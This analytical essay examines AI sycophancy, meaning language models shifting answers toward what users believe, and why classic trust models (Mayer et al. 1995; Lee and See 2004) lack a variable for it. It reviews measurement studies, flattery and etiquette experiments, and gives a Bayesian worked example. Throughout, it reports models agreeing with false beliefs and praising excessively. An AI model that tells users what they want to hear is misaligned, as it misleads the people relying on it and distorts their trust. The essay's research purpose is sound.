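# Where agreement-seeking fits in models of trust: ability, benevolence and integrity; performance, process and purpose

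## The two trust models and what agreement-seeking means

Trust researchers study why one party becomes willing to depend on another whose actions it cannot fully check. Organisational scholars developed much of this research to explain relations between managers, employees and colleagues, and engineers later applied it to machines such as autopilots and process controllers. Much of the vocabulary that researchers now apply to artificial intelligence comes from two works. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) traces trust in a person to that person's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) traces trust in a machine to its performance, process and purpose.

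Neither model has a variable for agreement-seeking, the tendency to shift answers towards what the user already thinks or wants, regardless of the evidence. Chatbots often do this, and AI researchers usually call it sycophancy. Many of them also use that word for praise and emotional validation, so agreement-seeking is the narrower term.

### Trust between people

Mayer and colleagues define trust as the willingness of one party, the trustor, "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", the trustee. The trustor accepts this vulnerability because they expect the trustee to do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not they can monitor or control the trustee.

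Being vulnerable means having something to lose, which distinguishes trust from ideas such as cooperation and predictability that earlier writers had confused with it. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they don't trust if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. A boss who reliably punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that predictability makes subordinates less willing to bring it. The definition also requires an identifiable trustee whom the trustor sees as acting by choice. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it in this sense.

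In the model, three factors on the trustee's side raise or lower trust: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means the "skills, competencies, and characteristics" that give the trustee influence in a particular domain, so a manager may trust a gifted analyst with technical work but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee wants to do good to the trustor, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". It implies an attachment to this trustor in particular. Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Someone who pursues profit at any cost keeps to a principle, but a trustor who rejects that principle won't see them as having integrity. Trustors judge integrity from the consistency of the trustee's past actions, other people's reports, signs of a sense of justice, and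 the match between words and deeds.

Mayer and colleagues use the example of an employee, the protégé, who is considering a possible mentor, to show that ability, benevolence or integrity can be missing while the other two are present. A mentor who knows the profession and the company well and is politically astute could help the protégé, but may not be willing to. A mentor who has always dealt honourably may lack the knowledge to be useful. A mentor with both integrity and outstanding ability may have no attachment to the protégé, who would then hesitate to confess a mistake. A benevolent mentor might shield the protégé from the consequences, while a less benevolent one might use the confession in whatever way most helps the company. A kindly mentor who does not know what to say to whom could seriously harm the protégé's career.

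Mayer and colleagues add a harder case, in which a very able manager who shows little integrity in dealing with other people becomes attached to one employee and keeps giving that employee resources at others' expense. The employee sees every sign of benevolence but also has reason to wonder when the manager will treat them the same way as the others. Mayer and colleagues leave the outcome open. This is the closest their paper comes to describing a trustee who unfairly takes the trustor's side.

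Such cases also depend partly on the trustor's propensity to trust, a stable, general willingness to trust others that varies with personality, upbringing and culture. It matters most before the trustor knows anything about the trustee, and afterwards it can strengthen the effect of the other factors. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early on, when the trustor can learn about it from third parties, and benevolence to matter more as the trustor gains direct experience of the trustee.

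Trust in this model is a willingness to take a risk, and the trustor takes the risk only by acting, for instance when a supervisor hands an important account to a subordinate. Mayer and colleagues propose that the trustor compares trust with perceived risk and goes ahead if trust is greater. Perceived risk here means the likely gains and losses, leaving aside the trustor's beliefs about the trustee. A person can therefore trust an adviser a good deal and still ignore the advice when the stakes are high.

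A good outcome then raises the trustor's view of the trustee's ability, benevolence or integrity, and a bad one lowers it. The revised view affects how much the trustor trusts the trustee next time. Which quality the trustor reassesses depends on how they explain the outcome.

### Trust in machines

Lee and See started with accidents in which people relied too much on automation. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in paper mills made the opposite mistake when they rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call inappropriate reliance "misuse" and the rejection of capable automation "disuse".

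Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. They class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The willingness that Mayer and colleagues call trust is an intention, so it comes one step later in this sequence. Under both models, watching what people do does not reveal how much they trust. An operator may trust a controller but leave it off because engaging it takes too long, and workload and self-confidence also affect the choice.

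Lee and See's main concern is whether trust is appropriate. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and can lead to disuse. Lee and See add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when large differences between systems produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is the degree to which a person trusts a particular function, or trusts the system at a particular moment, instead of trusting the system as a whole.

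People base their trust in automation on three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does, including its current and past operation, its reliability and its predictability. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Purpose is why its designers developed it, and whether people are using it as they intended. People also infer one kind from another. An operator who watches a controller for a month forms a view of how it works, and from that may infer what its designers intended. Lee and See report that trust tends to be robust when it has several of these bases and can be fragile when it has only one.

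They map the three bases onto the earlier model as follows.

| Mayer and colleagues | What the trustor believes about a person | Lee and See | What the user knows or infers about a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Has the skills to get results in this domain | Performance | What it does, and how reliably |
| Integrity | Keeps to principles that the trustor accepts | Process | How it works, and whether that suits the task |
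| Benevolence | Wants to do good to the trustor, profit aside | Purpose | Why its designers made it, and whether this use fits their intent |

The two models correspond less closely than they appear to in the table. Mayer and colleagues treat unreliability as damage to integrity, whereas Lee and See treat reliability as part of performance. The difference between benevolence and purpose is larger. Lee and See acknowledge that a machine has no intentions, so they locate purpose in the designers' intentions, while noting that people may ascribe motives to automation with human features such as speech. They also restate benevolence as the degree to which the trustee's intentions and motives align with the trustor's. Under Mayer and colleagues' 1995 definition, a benevolent mentor wants what is good for the protégé and may therefore refuse what the protégé wants. Benevolence defined as aligned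 motives is easier to confuse with simply going along with the trustor.

### Agreement-seeking as dependence on the user's opinion

Researchers who study sycophancy do not agree on what it is. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of these experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but when they rated 24 specific behaviours, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, on a scale where 1 would mean complete agreement. Benchmark rankings also conflict. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of whether models give way to factual rebuttals, and as the least sycophantic on one that measures validation and indirectness in personal advice.

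A definition by dependence avoids much of this. Hold the evidence fixed and change only the user's stated opinion. If the answer moves with the opinion, the aid is agreement-seeking. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turned this counterfactual into a measurement. They took 500 prompts from each of three datasets (moral judgments on personal conflicts, comparisons between two answers, and contested yes-or-no questions) and appended remarks that nudged the model either towards or away from a given answer A. Their score is

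S = log₁₀ [ P(A | nudge towards A) ÷ P(A | nudge away from A) ]

with a small constant added to both probabilities to prevent division by zero. A score of zero means that the nudge makes no difference, and a score of 0.5 means that the model gives answer A about three times as often when the user leans that way. On the moral judgments the average ran from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly below zero on the contested questions, which means that it leaned a little against the user. The method needs no correct answer, so it works on matters of opinion.

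Whether an aid's answer depends on the user's view matters more than whether it agrees with that view. Suppose a tenancy contract requires two months' notice. A tenant reads it correctly, pastes in the clause, and asks two aids, one independent and one agreement-seeking, to confirm that the notice period is two months. Both correctly say yes. If the tenant had misread the clause and asked them to confirm one month, the independent aid would still have answered two months, but the agreement-seeking aid would have answered one.

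Many studies instead use correctness to separate sycophantic from genuine agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that can answer 18 − 12 correctly, and counts its agreement as sycophantic if the user says 5 and genuine if the user says 6. This is a sensible way to label single replies, but it would label both aids' replies to the careful tenant as genuine agreement. Dependence is a property of the aid across possible conversations, so a single reply can't show it.

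The definition needs refining because a user's opinion can be evidence. A nurse who doubts a dosage gives an aid some reason to check it again. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that the fault is giving the user's assertion more weight than the support available at the time justifies, regardless of whether the assertion turns out to be right. They attached false claims to exam questions that four frontier models could otherwise answer. An apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work, swayed the models far more often than the user did. But an unsupported claim swayed them more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

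*BASIL* (Atwell et al., 2025) uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how far an answer should move, and counts any movement beyond that as sycophancy. The accuracy of this measure depends on the accuracy of the estimates used in the calculation.

A model can also score low because it is stubborn. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Half of the suggestions in this test were correct, so Opus must have rejected some correct ones. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) requires that a model keep its answers under pressure and change them when the evidence changes, and it counts failing either condition as sycophancy. Ignoring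 evidence does make an aid worse, but it is a separate fault from agreement-seeking.

The definition does not mention motive. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that sycophancy in people is deliberate and serves the flatterer's interests, whereas in AI systems it emerges from training data and objectives that favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested whether models agree for the sake of an audience by telling them either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. Answers shifted towards the user's false belief by about the same amount in both conditions. Users may well still read a motive into the behaviour, and the trust models concern what users read into it.

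### Shifting a stance, praising the user, sounding warm

Studies of sycophancy and trust often mix agreement-seeking with two other behaviours. One is praise, which includes flattery in the sense of praise given to please. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise as positive statements about the user's attributes, performance or products. "That is a brilliant insight" counts, but "I understand why you feel that way" does not. A model can praise a user while contradicting them, or agree without praising them. Praise is excessive when it exceeds what the contribution deserves from that person. Congratulating a small child on simple arithmetic is appropriate, but congratulating an engineer on the same sum is not. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of its replies on moral reasoning and 0.3% of its replies to chemistry questions.

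Warmth is a matter of manner, so an aid can kindly tell the tenant that the notice period is two months, not one. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent, through signals of friendliness, sociability and trustworthiness. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) states that warmth, politeness, appropriate empathy and genuine agreement are sycophantic only if they displace independent judgment. Most experts in Ye and colleagues' survey seem to draw a similar line. On a scale from −3 to +3, they gave unwarranted praise an average of 1.74, while behaviours that convey deference or comfort only through tone or omission averaged 0.14, close to neutral.

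Evidence from inside the models also supports the separation. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost indistinguishable in the early layers but nearly separate by layer 25, while the direction for praise was distinct from both throughout. Strengthening or weakening one direction changed the corresponding behaviour and barely affected the others. The main experiments used simple sums and facts, but the separation also held in freer conversations.

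Warmth and agreement-seeking are separable, but training a model to be warmer can also make it more agreement-seeking. Ibrahim and colleagues retrained five language models to sound warmer while trying to keep the content of the training replies the same. The retrained models' error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and was 11 points higher than the originals' when the user stated a false belief. Retraining three of the models on cold, blunt replies did not consistently make them less accurate. A study that compares a warm chatbot with a neutral one may therefore be varying both warmth and agreement-seeking.

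Experiments have separated these behaviours to different degrees. In Sun and Wang's *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adapted its stance to theirs or kept a balanced one, and that spoke in either a complimentary or a neutral manner. This isolates stance, but the complimentary manner combines praise with a warm tone, so the effects of those two can't be separated. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) came closer to isolating agreement-seeking, because they gave every chatbot the same instructions on tone, formatting and style and varied only how it responded to the participant's views.

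### Perceived and actual trustworthiness

Perceived trustworthiness is what the user believes about the aid, and actual trustworthiness is what is true of it. The 1995 model considers only perceptions, so a mentor's real goodwill affects the protégé's trust only as far as the protégé detects it. Lee and See include actual trustworthiness through calibration, which compares trust with what the system can do. Their diagram of calibration labels the axis for automation capability "trustworthiness". This works well enough for an autopilot, but the diagram has no separate scale for whether a system's actual workings or purpose deserve people's trust.

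Users have to infer qualities they cannot observe from signs they can, which are called cues. Agreement, praise and a warm tone are all cues. In the tenancy example, the quality that separates the two aids would show only in an answer that neither gave. Both give the tenant the same cue, so the tenant has no grounds for trusting one more than the other.

The feedback loop in Mayer and colleagues' model does not reliably correct this. The careful tenant gives two months' notice, everything goes smoothly, and the tenant's opinion of both aids improves equally. Only a tenant who misread the contract, followed the agreement-seeking aid and lost a month's rent would learn the difference between them. When someone asks an aid whether they behaved fairly in a quarrel, there may never be an outcome that shows whether the answer was right.

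Researchers can find a model's actual tendency to seek agreement by asking the same question again with the opposite opinion attached, which ordinary users seldom do. Finding out what users perceive takes a different kind of study. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reports that none of the sycophancy measures it reviewed explicitly assessed how people perceive the behaviour. Rating instruments such as *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) have since begun to fill that gap.

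## Why the older models had no variable for an aid that agrees

Both models are older than the chatbots that made agreement-seeking a practical problem, but their age only partly explains why they leave it out. People have always agreed with one another to win favour, and by 2004 psychologists had already tested computers that flattered their users. Agreement had no place in either model because of the kind of trustee each team had in mind. Lee and See wrote about machines whose output did not depend on what the operator thought. Mayer and colleagues wrote about managers and co-workers whose qualities the trustor tries to judge, but did not ask how the trustor's own opinions might change the trustee's behaviour.

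### Machines without motives

Lee and See took much of their theory from research on trust between people, but they warn that trust in automation differs, partly because automation lacks intentionality, or aims and motives of its own. This matters most for purpose, the counterpart of benevolence. Between people, this basis of trust rests on loyalty, goodwill and shared values, which Lee and See regard as the most fundamental elements of trust. A pump controller has none of these, so Lee and See use the designers' intentions instead. Operators who have been told what the designers meant the automation to do will tend to trust it to do that job. In an experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who read a description of the automation's purpose began with high trust of this kind.

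Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, dealt with the same difficulty by arguing that computers can inherit intentions from the people who make them, the people who distribute them, or users who adopt them to change their own attitudes or behaviour.

Judging an aid by what its designers intended works for a program that a clinic gives smokers to help them quit. It works badly for agreement-seeking, which can emerge from training without anyone intending it. A company can set out to build an accurate assistant and end up with an agreeable one, and a user who knew exactly what the designers wanted would still not know about the tendency.

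### Machines that did not adjust to the user

Lee and See also argue that trust in machines lacks symmetry. Between people, each party is aware of the other's behaviour, intentions and trust, and how people are perceived affects what they do. Someone may act in a trustworthy way to get a favourable response. Lee and See say that nothing like this happens between people and machines. Their description of what machines lack is the closest they come to describing agreement-seeking.

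As evidence, they cite an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants operated a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could hand it to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator but was really the same controller. Participants who thought that others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed human. This belief made no such difference among those who knew they were dealing with automation.

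The experiment shows an asymmetry in how people behave towards machines. It could not show whether a machine might adjust to people, because both groups dealt with the same controller, which nobody had built to take account of their opinions. The autopilots, navigation aids, hazard warnings and engine monitors in the rest of Lee and See's review were not built to do so either. An altitude alarm, for example, would be useless if it went silent whenever the pilot felt sure of the altitude.

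The output of ordinary automation depends only on the state of the plant, *s*, and can be written *f*(*s*). The output of an agreement-seeking aid also depends on the operator's opinion of that state, *o*, so it is *f*(*s*, *o*). Lee and See's diagram of trust and reliance has no path from the operator's opinion to the automation's output. In the diagram, the operator's beliefs affect trust, trust affects reliance, and reliance gives the operator more chances to observe the automation. The automation's performance varies with things like the weather and poor maintenance, but not with what the operator believes. An operator who compares an ordinary instrument with their own judgment therefore has two separate readings of the plant, whereas an agreement-seeking aid's reading is partly a copy of the operator's judgment.

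Lee and See knew of machines that respond to people. They mention affective computing, in which a computer senses the user's emotional state and responds to it, and adaptive automation, which moves tasks between person and machine according to what each can handle at the time. In one flight simulation, the system returned engine monitoring to participants for 10 minutes, which substantially improved their later detection of automation failures. Another study in the review, by Rilling and colleagues, recorded brain activity while people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Of two brain regions that were active after people cooperated with each other, one was also active when a computer responded cooperatively to the player's moves. These machines adjusted their manner, the division of labour or their moves in a game, but none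 adjusted a statement of fact.

A system can adjust to a user without having motives or awareness. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described an experiment in which 69 students wore virtual-reality helmets and watched a digital head and shoulders talk for 195 seconds about a proposed campus security policy. For half of the students, the figure copied their own head movements with a four-second delay. For the rest, it repeated the previous participant's movements. The researchers excluded eight students who noticed the mimicry. The remaining students in the copied group rated the figure as more persuasive and more likeable than the other group did. The figure was following a simple rule, but that rule made its behaviour depend on the person watching.

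Lee and See define symmetry as mutual awareness. A chatbot may well lack that, just as it may lack motives, so both of their statements about machines could still be true. But it no longer follows that the machine's output is independent of the user's opinion, as readers could assume in 2004.

### A trustee whose qualities the trustor judges

This explanation can't cover the 1995 model, because people do adjust to one another. Mayer and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their model covers only a particular trustor's trust in a particular trustee, and that they did not design it to examine how mutual trust develops. The model does not include the trustor's opinions on other matters.

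Their example of the boss who punishes people for bringing bad news can show what this leaves out. They consider only whether a subordinate would trust the boss, but the boss also has to decide whether to trust the subordinates, who will bring mostly good news. If the boss comes to trust the people who bring it, the boss is the trustor and the subordinates are agreement-seeking trustees. The model can represent the boss's trust in each subordinate, but not the fact that the boss's own reactions produced the behaviour that trust is based on.

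Mayer and colleagues come closer to describing a trustee who responds to the trustor's attitude when they discuss how trust changes over time. They cite Kruglanski's suggestion that employees may take close surveillance as a sign of distrust and retaliate by double-crossing the supervisor when they can. The supervisor expects this and keeps watching them. The employees in this example respond with hostility, not agreement. The model's own feedback loop changes only how the trustor sees the trustee, not how the trustee behaves.

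Mayer and colleagues also hoped that a better understanding of trust would help organisations to build it "through means other than interpersonal similarity", which is close to agreement. They cite a projection that the minority share of the American workforce would grow from 17% in the late 1980s to over 25% by 2000, and a survey in which 27% of American companies were introducing self-directed teams. More employees would have to work closely with people from very different backgrounds, and fewer could rely on similarity and shared experience to get along. Mayer and colleagues therefore had little reason to make similarity of opinion central to their model.

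Mayer and colleagues also wanted a short list of factors. They argued that three could account for most of what makes a person seem trustworthy, although some earlier researchers had proposed as many as ten. To keep the list short, they set aside some questions about how people form their perceptions. For example, they accept that inconsistent behaviour and unacceptable principles are different reasons for doubting someone's integrity, but argue that only the resulting level of perceived integrity matters. The same reasoning would exclude agreement, which is one possible reason for seeing somebody as able, kind or honest.

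### Traces of agreement in the two models

Mayer and colleagues touch on agreement in their discussion of context. They write that an employee who sees a new supervisor's attitudes and preferences as similar to their own will perceive more benevolence in that supervisor, an idea they take from older research on attraction between people. This is very close to a prediction that a chatbot which echoes a user's attitudes will seem to care more about the user. The similarity doesn't have to be real, because the employee is responding to perceived similarity.

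They nevertheless treat similarity as a circumstance. In a neighbouring example, a protégé thinks less of a mentor's ability to help after top management changes its philosophy, because the mentor's skills, though unchanged, now count for less in the organisation. Similarly, the supervisor happens to share the employee's attitudes. Nobody in the passage adopts an attitude to be liked, and none of the paper's six formal propositions mentions similarity.

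In the same discussion, Mayer and colleagues note that employees may question the integrity of a middle manager whose decision conflicts with earlier ones, but stop doing so when they learn that the order came from above. They add that strong organisational controls can inhibit trust, because people may interpret a trustee's actions as responses to the controls instead of as signs of trustworthiness. By this logic, users who realise that an aid is agreeing because of what they have just said should give the agreement little weight, while those who don't realise this have no reason to discount it and will treat it like any other favourable sign.

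Receptivity, one of ten conditions of trust in an inventory Butler published in 1991, is another trace. Mayer and colleagues argue that their three factors cover all ten, and that a trustor who finds a trustee lacking in receptivity, loyalty, openness or availability will see less benevolence. In ordinary usage, receptive people are open to others' ideas but don't have to adopt them. A doctor can listen carefully to a patient's theory about a symptom and then explain why it is wrong, but a doctor who accepts the theory may seem more receptive to the patient. Mayer and colleagues consider only what happens when receptivity is too low. When receptivity is treated as part of benevolence, more of it can only increase trust, and the model has no variable for a trustee who accepts the trustor's ideas too readily.

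Both papers also tabulate the factors that earlier researchers had proposed, and neither includes agreement with the trustor's opinions. Mayer and colleagues cover 23 earlier works. Apart from receptivity, the nearest items are Giffin's personal attraction, the shared values of Hart and colleagues, and Sitkin and Roth's value congruence, which the two trust models place under different headings. Jones, James and Bruni also list behaviour relevant to the trustor's needs and desires. Both an agreeable trustee and one who often disagrees might do well on any of these factors.

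Lee and See sort the factors from 14 works into performance, process and purpose. Three of the factors, all from a 1993 study by Moorman, Deshpande and Zaltman, concern the trustee's manner. Lee and See assign sincerity and tactfulness to process, and congeniality to performance, alongside expertise. Sincerity and tactfulness can conflict, as when a friend tactfully praises a speech they found dull. If a researcher combined the two into a single process score, an aid's tact could offset its lack of sincerity.

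Both papers allow for a trustee who could gain by deceiving the trustor. Hovland, Janis and Kelley, who studied communication and attitude change at Yale, had already made the motive to lie a factor in a speaker's credibility. Mayer and colleagues connect this motive with low benevolence, and Lee and See place it under purpose. It lowers trust when the trustor suspects it. Agreement, where it appears at all, is part of the context or a minor matter of manner, and it tends to raise trust. Neither paper combines the two ideas in a trustee who agrees because people reward agreement.

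### Personality and etiquette in machines

Lee and See did cite research on computers with social qualities. According to the similarity-attraction hypothesis, people are drawn to others with personalities like their own, and Nass and Lee found that this extends to software. Dominant users tended to prefer a computer that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Here too, a match between user and machine increases acceptance, but the match is in personality. Both phrases can introduce the same recommendation, so the software could match a user's personality and still tell them they were wrong.

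A match in performance doesn't guarantee trust either. Lee and See report a study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the automation's performance was based on the participants' own behaviour and was exactly as good as theirs. The participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation. If agreement increases trust in a machine, it is probably because the user notices the agreement, not merely because the user and the machine would have done the same thing.

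The other social idea in Lee and See's review was computer etiquette, which they took from Miller. Miller argued that people expect machines to behave in ways that suit the machine's role and the setting. Lee and See thought that etiquette might affect trust by shaping how people categorize a machine. If it behaves like a competent colleague, people expect it to perform like one. Lee and See warned that people who put a machine in the wrong category could form distorted expectations of what it can do and trust it inappropriately. The warning applies readily to a chatbot that sounds like a frank adviser but tends to tell users what they want to hear.

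Lee and See's concept of etiquette includes Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which require speakers to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. An aid that confirms a false belief to please the user is not being truthful, so agreement-seeking would be bad etiquette by this standard. In practice, as Dorneich and colleagues (2012) note, research on etiquette between people and computers dealt mainly with alarms. A badly designed alarm interrupts a busy operator with something irrelevant. Their own study was about when and how a machine should interrupt.

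The best-known experiment on etiquette and trust appears in Parasuraman and Miller's *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (2004). Unlike most research on computer etiquette, the paper concerns "largely unpersonified machines" used in safety-critical work. Guyton's *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* (2021) summarises the results. Sixteen people, some of them general aviation pilots, worked with a simulated flight alerting system that was either polite or rude and either 60% or 80% reliable. Participants performed better with the polite system and trusted it more. They did nearly as well with a polite system that was 60% reliable as with a rude one that was 80% reliable.

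This result matters for agreement-seeking because it shows that manner can affect trust even when accuracy stays the same. Its meaning is ambiguous. If people trust a system more because it is polite, and it is no more reliable, their trust matches its abilities less closely. But the participants also performed better, so good manners may have made the advice easier to use. Sixteen participants are too few to estimate either effect precisely. The advice also did not depend on the participants' diagnoses, so a polite message could contradict them as firmly as a rude one.

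Guyton followed this up with 208 students, who used a polite or a rude aid to dispatch taxis or to choose targets in a battlefield simulation. The results were less clear. In some conditions students did better with the rude aid. They gave the polite aid higher ratings on some trust questions, but one of these was about how confident they were that they could manage without the aid, and another was about how much they relied on it. Etiquette affected their answers about reliance only when the aid supported a decision, not when it just analysed information. Lee and See treat self-confidence and reliance as distinct from trust, so these answers are weaker evidence about trust than their label suggests.

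Guyton's definition of etiquette also separates it from pleasing people. Good etiquette means doing what suits the context, which need not be polite or nice. An order to stand back from an approaching train is abrupt but appropriate. A system could meet this definition by contradicting its user when that was most needed.

### Computers that flatter

The early work closest to agreement-seeking was on praise. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. The computer gave each person praise they had reason to think sincere, flattery they knew had no connection with their performance, or generic comments. The people who were flattered reported better moods, rated their own performance more highly, and thought better of the interaction and the computer than those who received generic comments. Their responses were similar to those of the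 people who received sincere praise.

Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person. This was striking for trust researchers because it meant that people could respond warmly to a machine without thinking it was sincere. But the experiment had 41 people in three groups, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size. The effects they list also concern mood, self-assessment and liking. Someone can enjoy a computer's company and still be unwilling to depend on its answers. The two trust models try to explain that willingness to depend, or the attitude behind it.

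The flattery was also noncontingent, meaning it did not vary with what the participant did. Agreement-seeking is contingent by definition, since the answer changes with the user's opinion. The word "sycophancy" covers both, which makes the difference easy to miss. The sycophants of 1997 only flattered, whereas *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency of language models to "excessively agree with, flatter, or validate users".

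Later experiments still focused on praise. Eun-Ju Lee (2008) had people play a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. One group received strictly factual feedback, and the other also received praise for their performance. Lee also varied the computer's apparent gender and whether it communicated through text with a cartoon character or through synthetic speech. *The more humanlike, the better* (2010) compared synthetic with recorded human speech in another trivia game and found that the human voice did not strengthen the effects of flattery.

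These experiments tested how people respond when a computer compliments them, and whether a more human presentation changes the response. In Lee's game, the computer gave compliments in addition to factual feedback. An agreement-seeking computer would have changed the feedback itself, by telling players who were sure of a wrong answer that they had got it right.

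## Ability and performance: agreement taken as evidence of competence

A player who was sure of a wrong answer would probably have concluded that such a computer was good at trivia. This effect would raise perceived ability in Mayer and colleagues' model and improve the user's view of performance in Lee and See's. To judge ability or performance, a user needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Someone who can't check an answer can still compare it with what they already believe. If they think they are usually right, an aid that usually agrees with them will look competent.

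### Agreement in place of accuracy

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested whether people judge a machine this way. The study asked 301 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had answered confidently and mostly in the same way. Lu and Yin set up three models that matched this majority answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases. All three models were right 70% of the time, and nobody learned which predictions were correct.

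People whose model had agreed with them more often thought it was more accurate, competent and reliable, and they trusted it more. They also relied on it more in ten further cases where all three models made the same predictions. When their own first answer differed from the model's, people in the 100% group switched to the model's answer more often than people in the 40% group, by about half a standard deviation. Agreement raised reliance both when the model was right and when it was wrong.

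People tended to be unsure about the ten later cases. Participants had therefore formed their opinion of the model on cases where they felt little need for help, and then applied it to cases where they needed help most. A model that does well on the first kind of case won't necessarily do well on the second.

Lu and Yin fixed their models' predictions in advance, so the models did not seek agreement. Their experiment shows that people treat agreement as a sign of ability, whatever produces it. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied something closer to agreement-seeking, because their virtual advisers responded to the answer each participant had just given. In one experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots, and then heard from one of four advisers. The chance that an adviser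 agreed depended on whether the participant had answered correctly. One adviser endorsed most correct answers and an even larger share of wrong ones, so it agreed about 80% of the time but was about 60% accurate. Another endorsed the same share of correct answers but few wrong ones, so it was about 80% accurate but agreed about 60% of the time.

The half of participants who received no feedback on individual answers rated the agreeable advisers as more competent, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings. The competence score combined questions about accuracy, likeability, trustworthiness and influence, so some of the effect may be liking. But the agreeable advisers also influenced participants' decisions more, even when the advisers disagreed with them. Accuracy also affected influence, but less than agreeableness did, which suggests that participants picked up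 slightly more about the advisers than their ratings showed.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates when it makes sense to judge an aid by agreement, though people may not reason this way.

Suppose that every question has a yes-or-no answer. The user is right with probability *p* and the aid with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, meaning that the aid is no more likely to be wrong when the user is wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

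P(agree) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If a user is right 80% of the time (*p* = 0.8), an aid that is right 90% of the time will agree with them in 0.72 + 0.02 = 74% of cases, and one that guesses at random will agree in 50%.

Now suppose that the user starts out thinking that the aid is equally likely to be good or guessing, and it agrees five times in a row. A good aid would do this with probability 0.74⁵, or about 0.222, and a guessing aid with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. By Bayes' rule,

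P(good, given five agreements) = 0.222 ÷ (0.222 + 0.031) ≈ 0.88

The user has gone from 50% to 88% confidence that the aid is good without checking any answers. People seem able to learn something in this way. In another of Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments, also with 46 participants, the advisers' answers were independent of the participants' own. Participants rated advisers who were right 80% of the time above those who were right 60%, and feedback made no reliable difference to how well participants told the two kinds of adviser apart. Among participants who got no feedback, however, the difference in ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

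The calculation changes if the aid might be an echo, which repeats the user's opinion whether that opinion is right or wrong. An echo's agreement is therefore no evidence of its competence. Suppose the user initially gives a 45% chance that the aid is good, 45% that it is guessing and 10% that it is an echo.

| Kind of aid | Chance of agreeing each time | Before any answers | After five agreements | After ten agreements |
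|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 74% | 45% | 47% | 18% |
| Guessing | 50% | 45% | 7% | Less than 1% |
| Echo | 100% | 10% | 47% | 82% |

Five agreements nearly rule out the possibility that the aid is guessing, but they leave the user barely more confident than before that it is good. After ten, the unbroken agreement is evidence against the aid being good, because even a good aid would probably have disagreed by then. One disagreement would rule out an echo. If the aid had agreed four times and disagreed once, the probability that it was good would be 71%. A user who has considered the possibility of an echo should therefore rate an aid more highly if it has disagreed with them once than if it has always agreed.

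The echo's answers are right 80% of the time, as often as the user's own, so the user would have done equally well alone.

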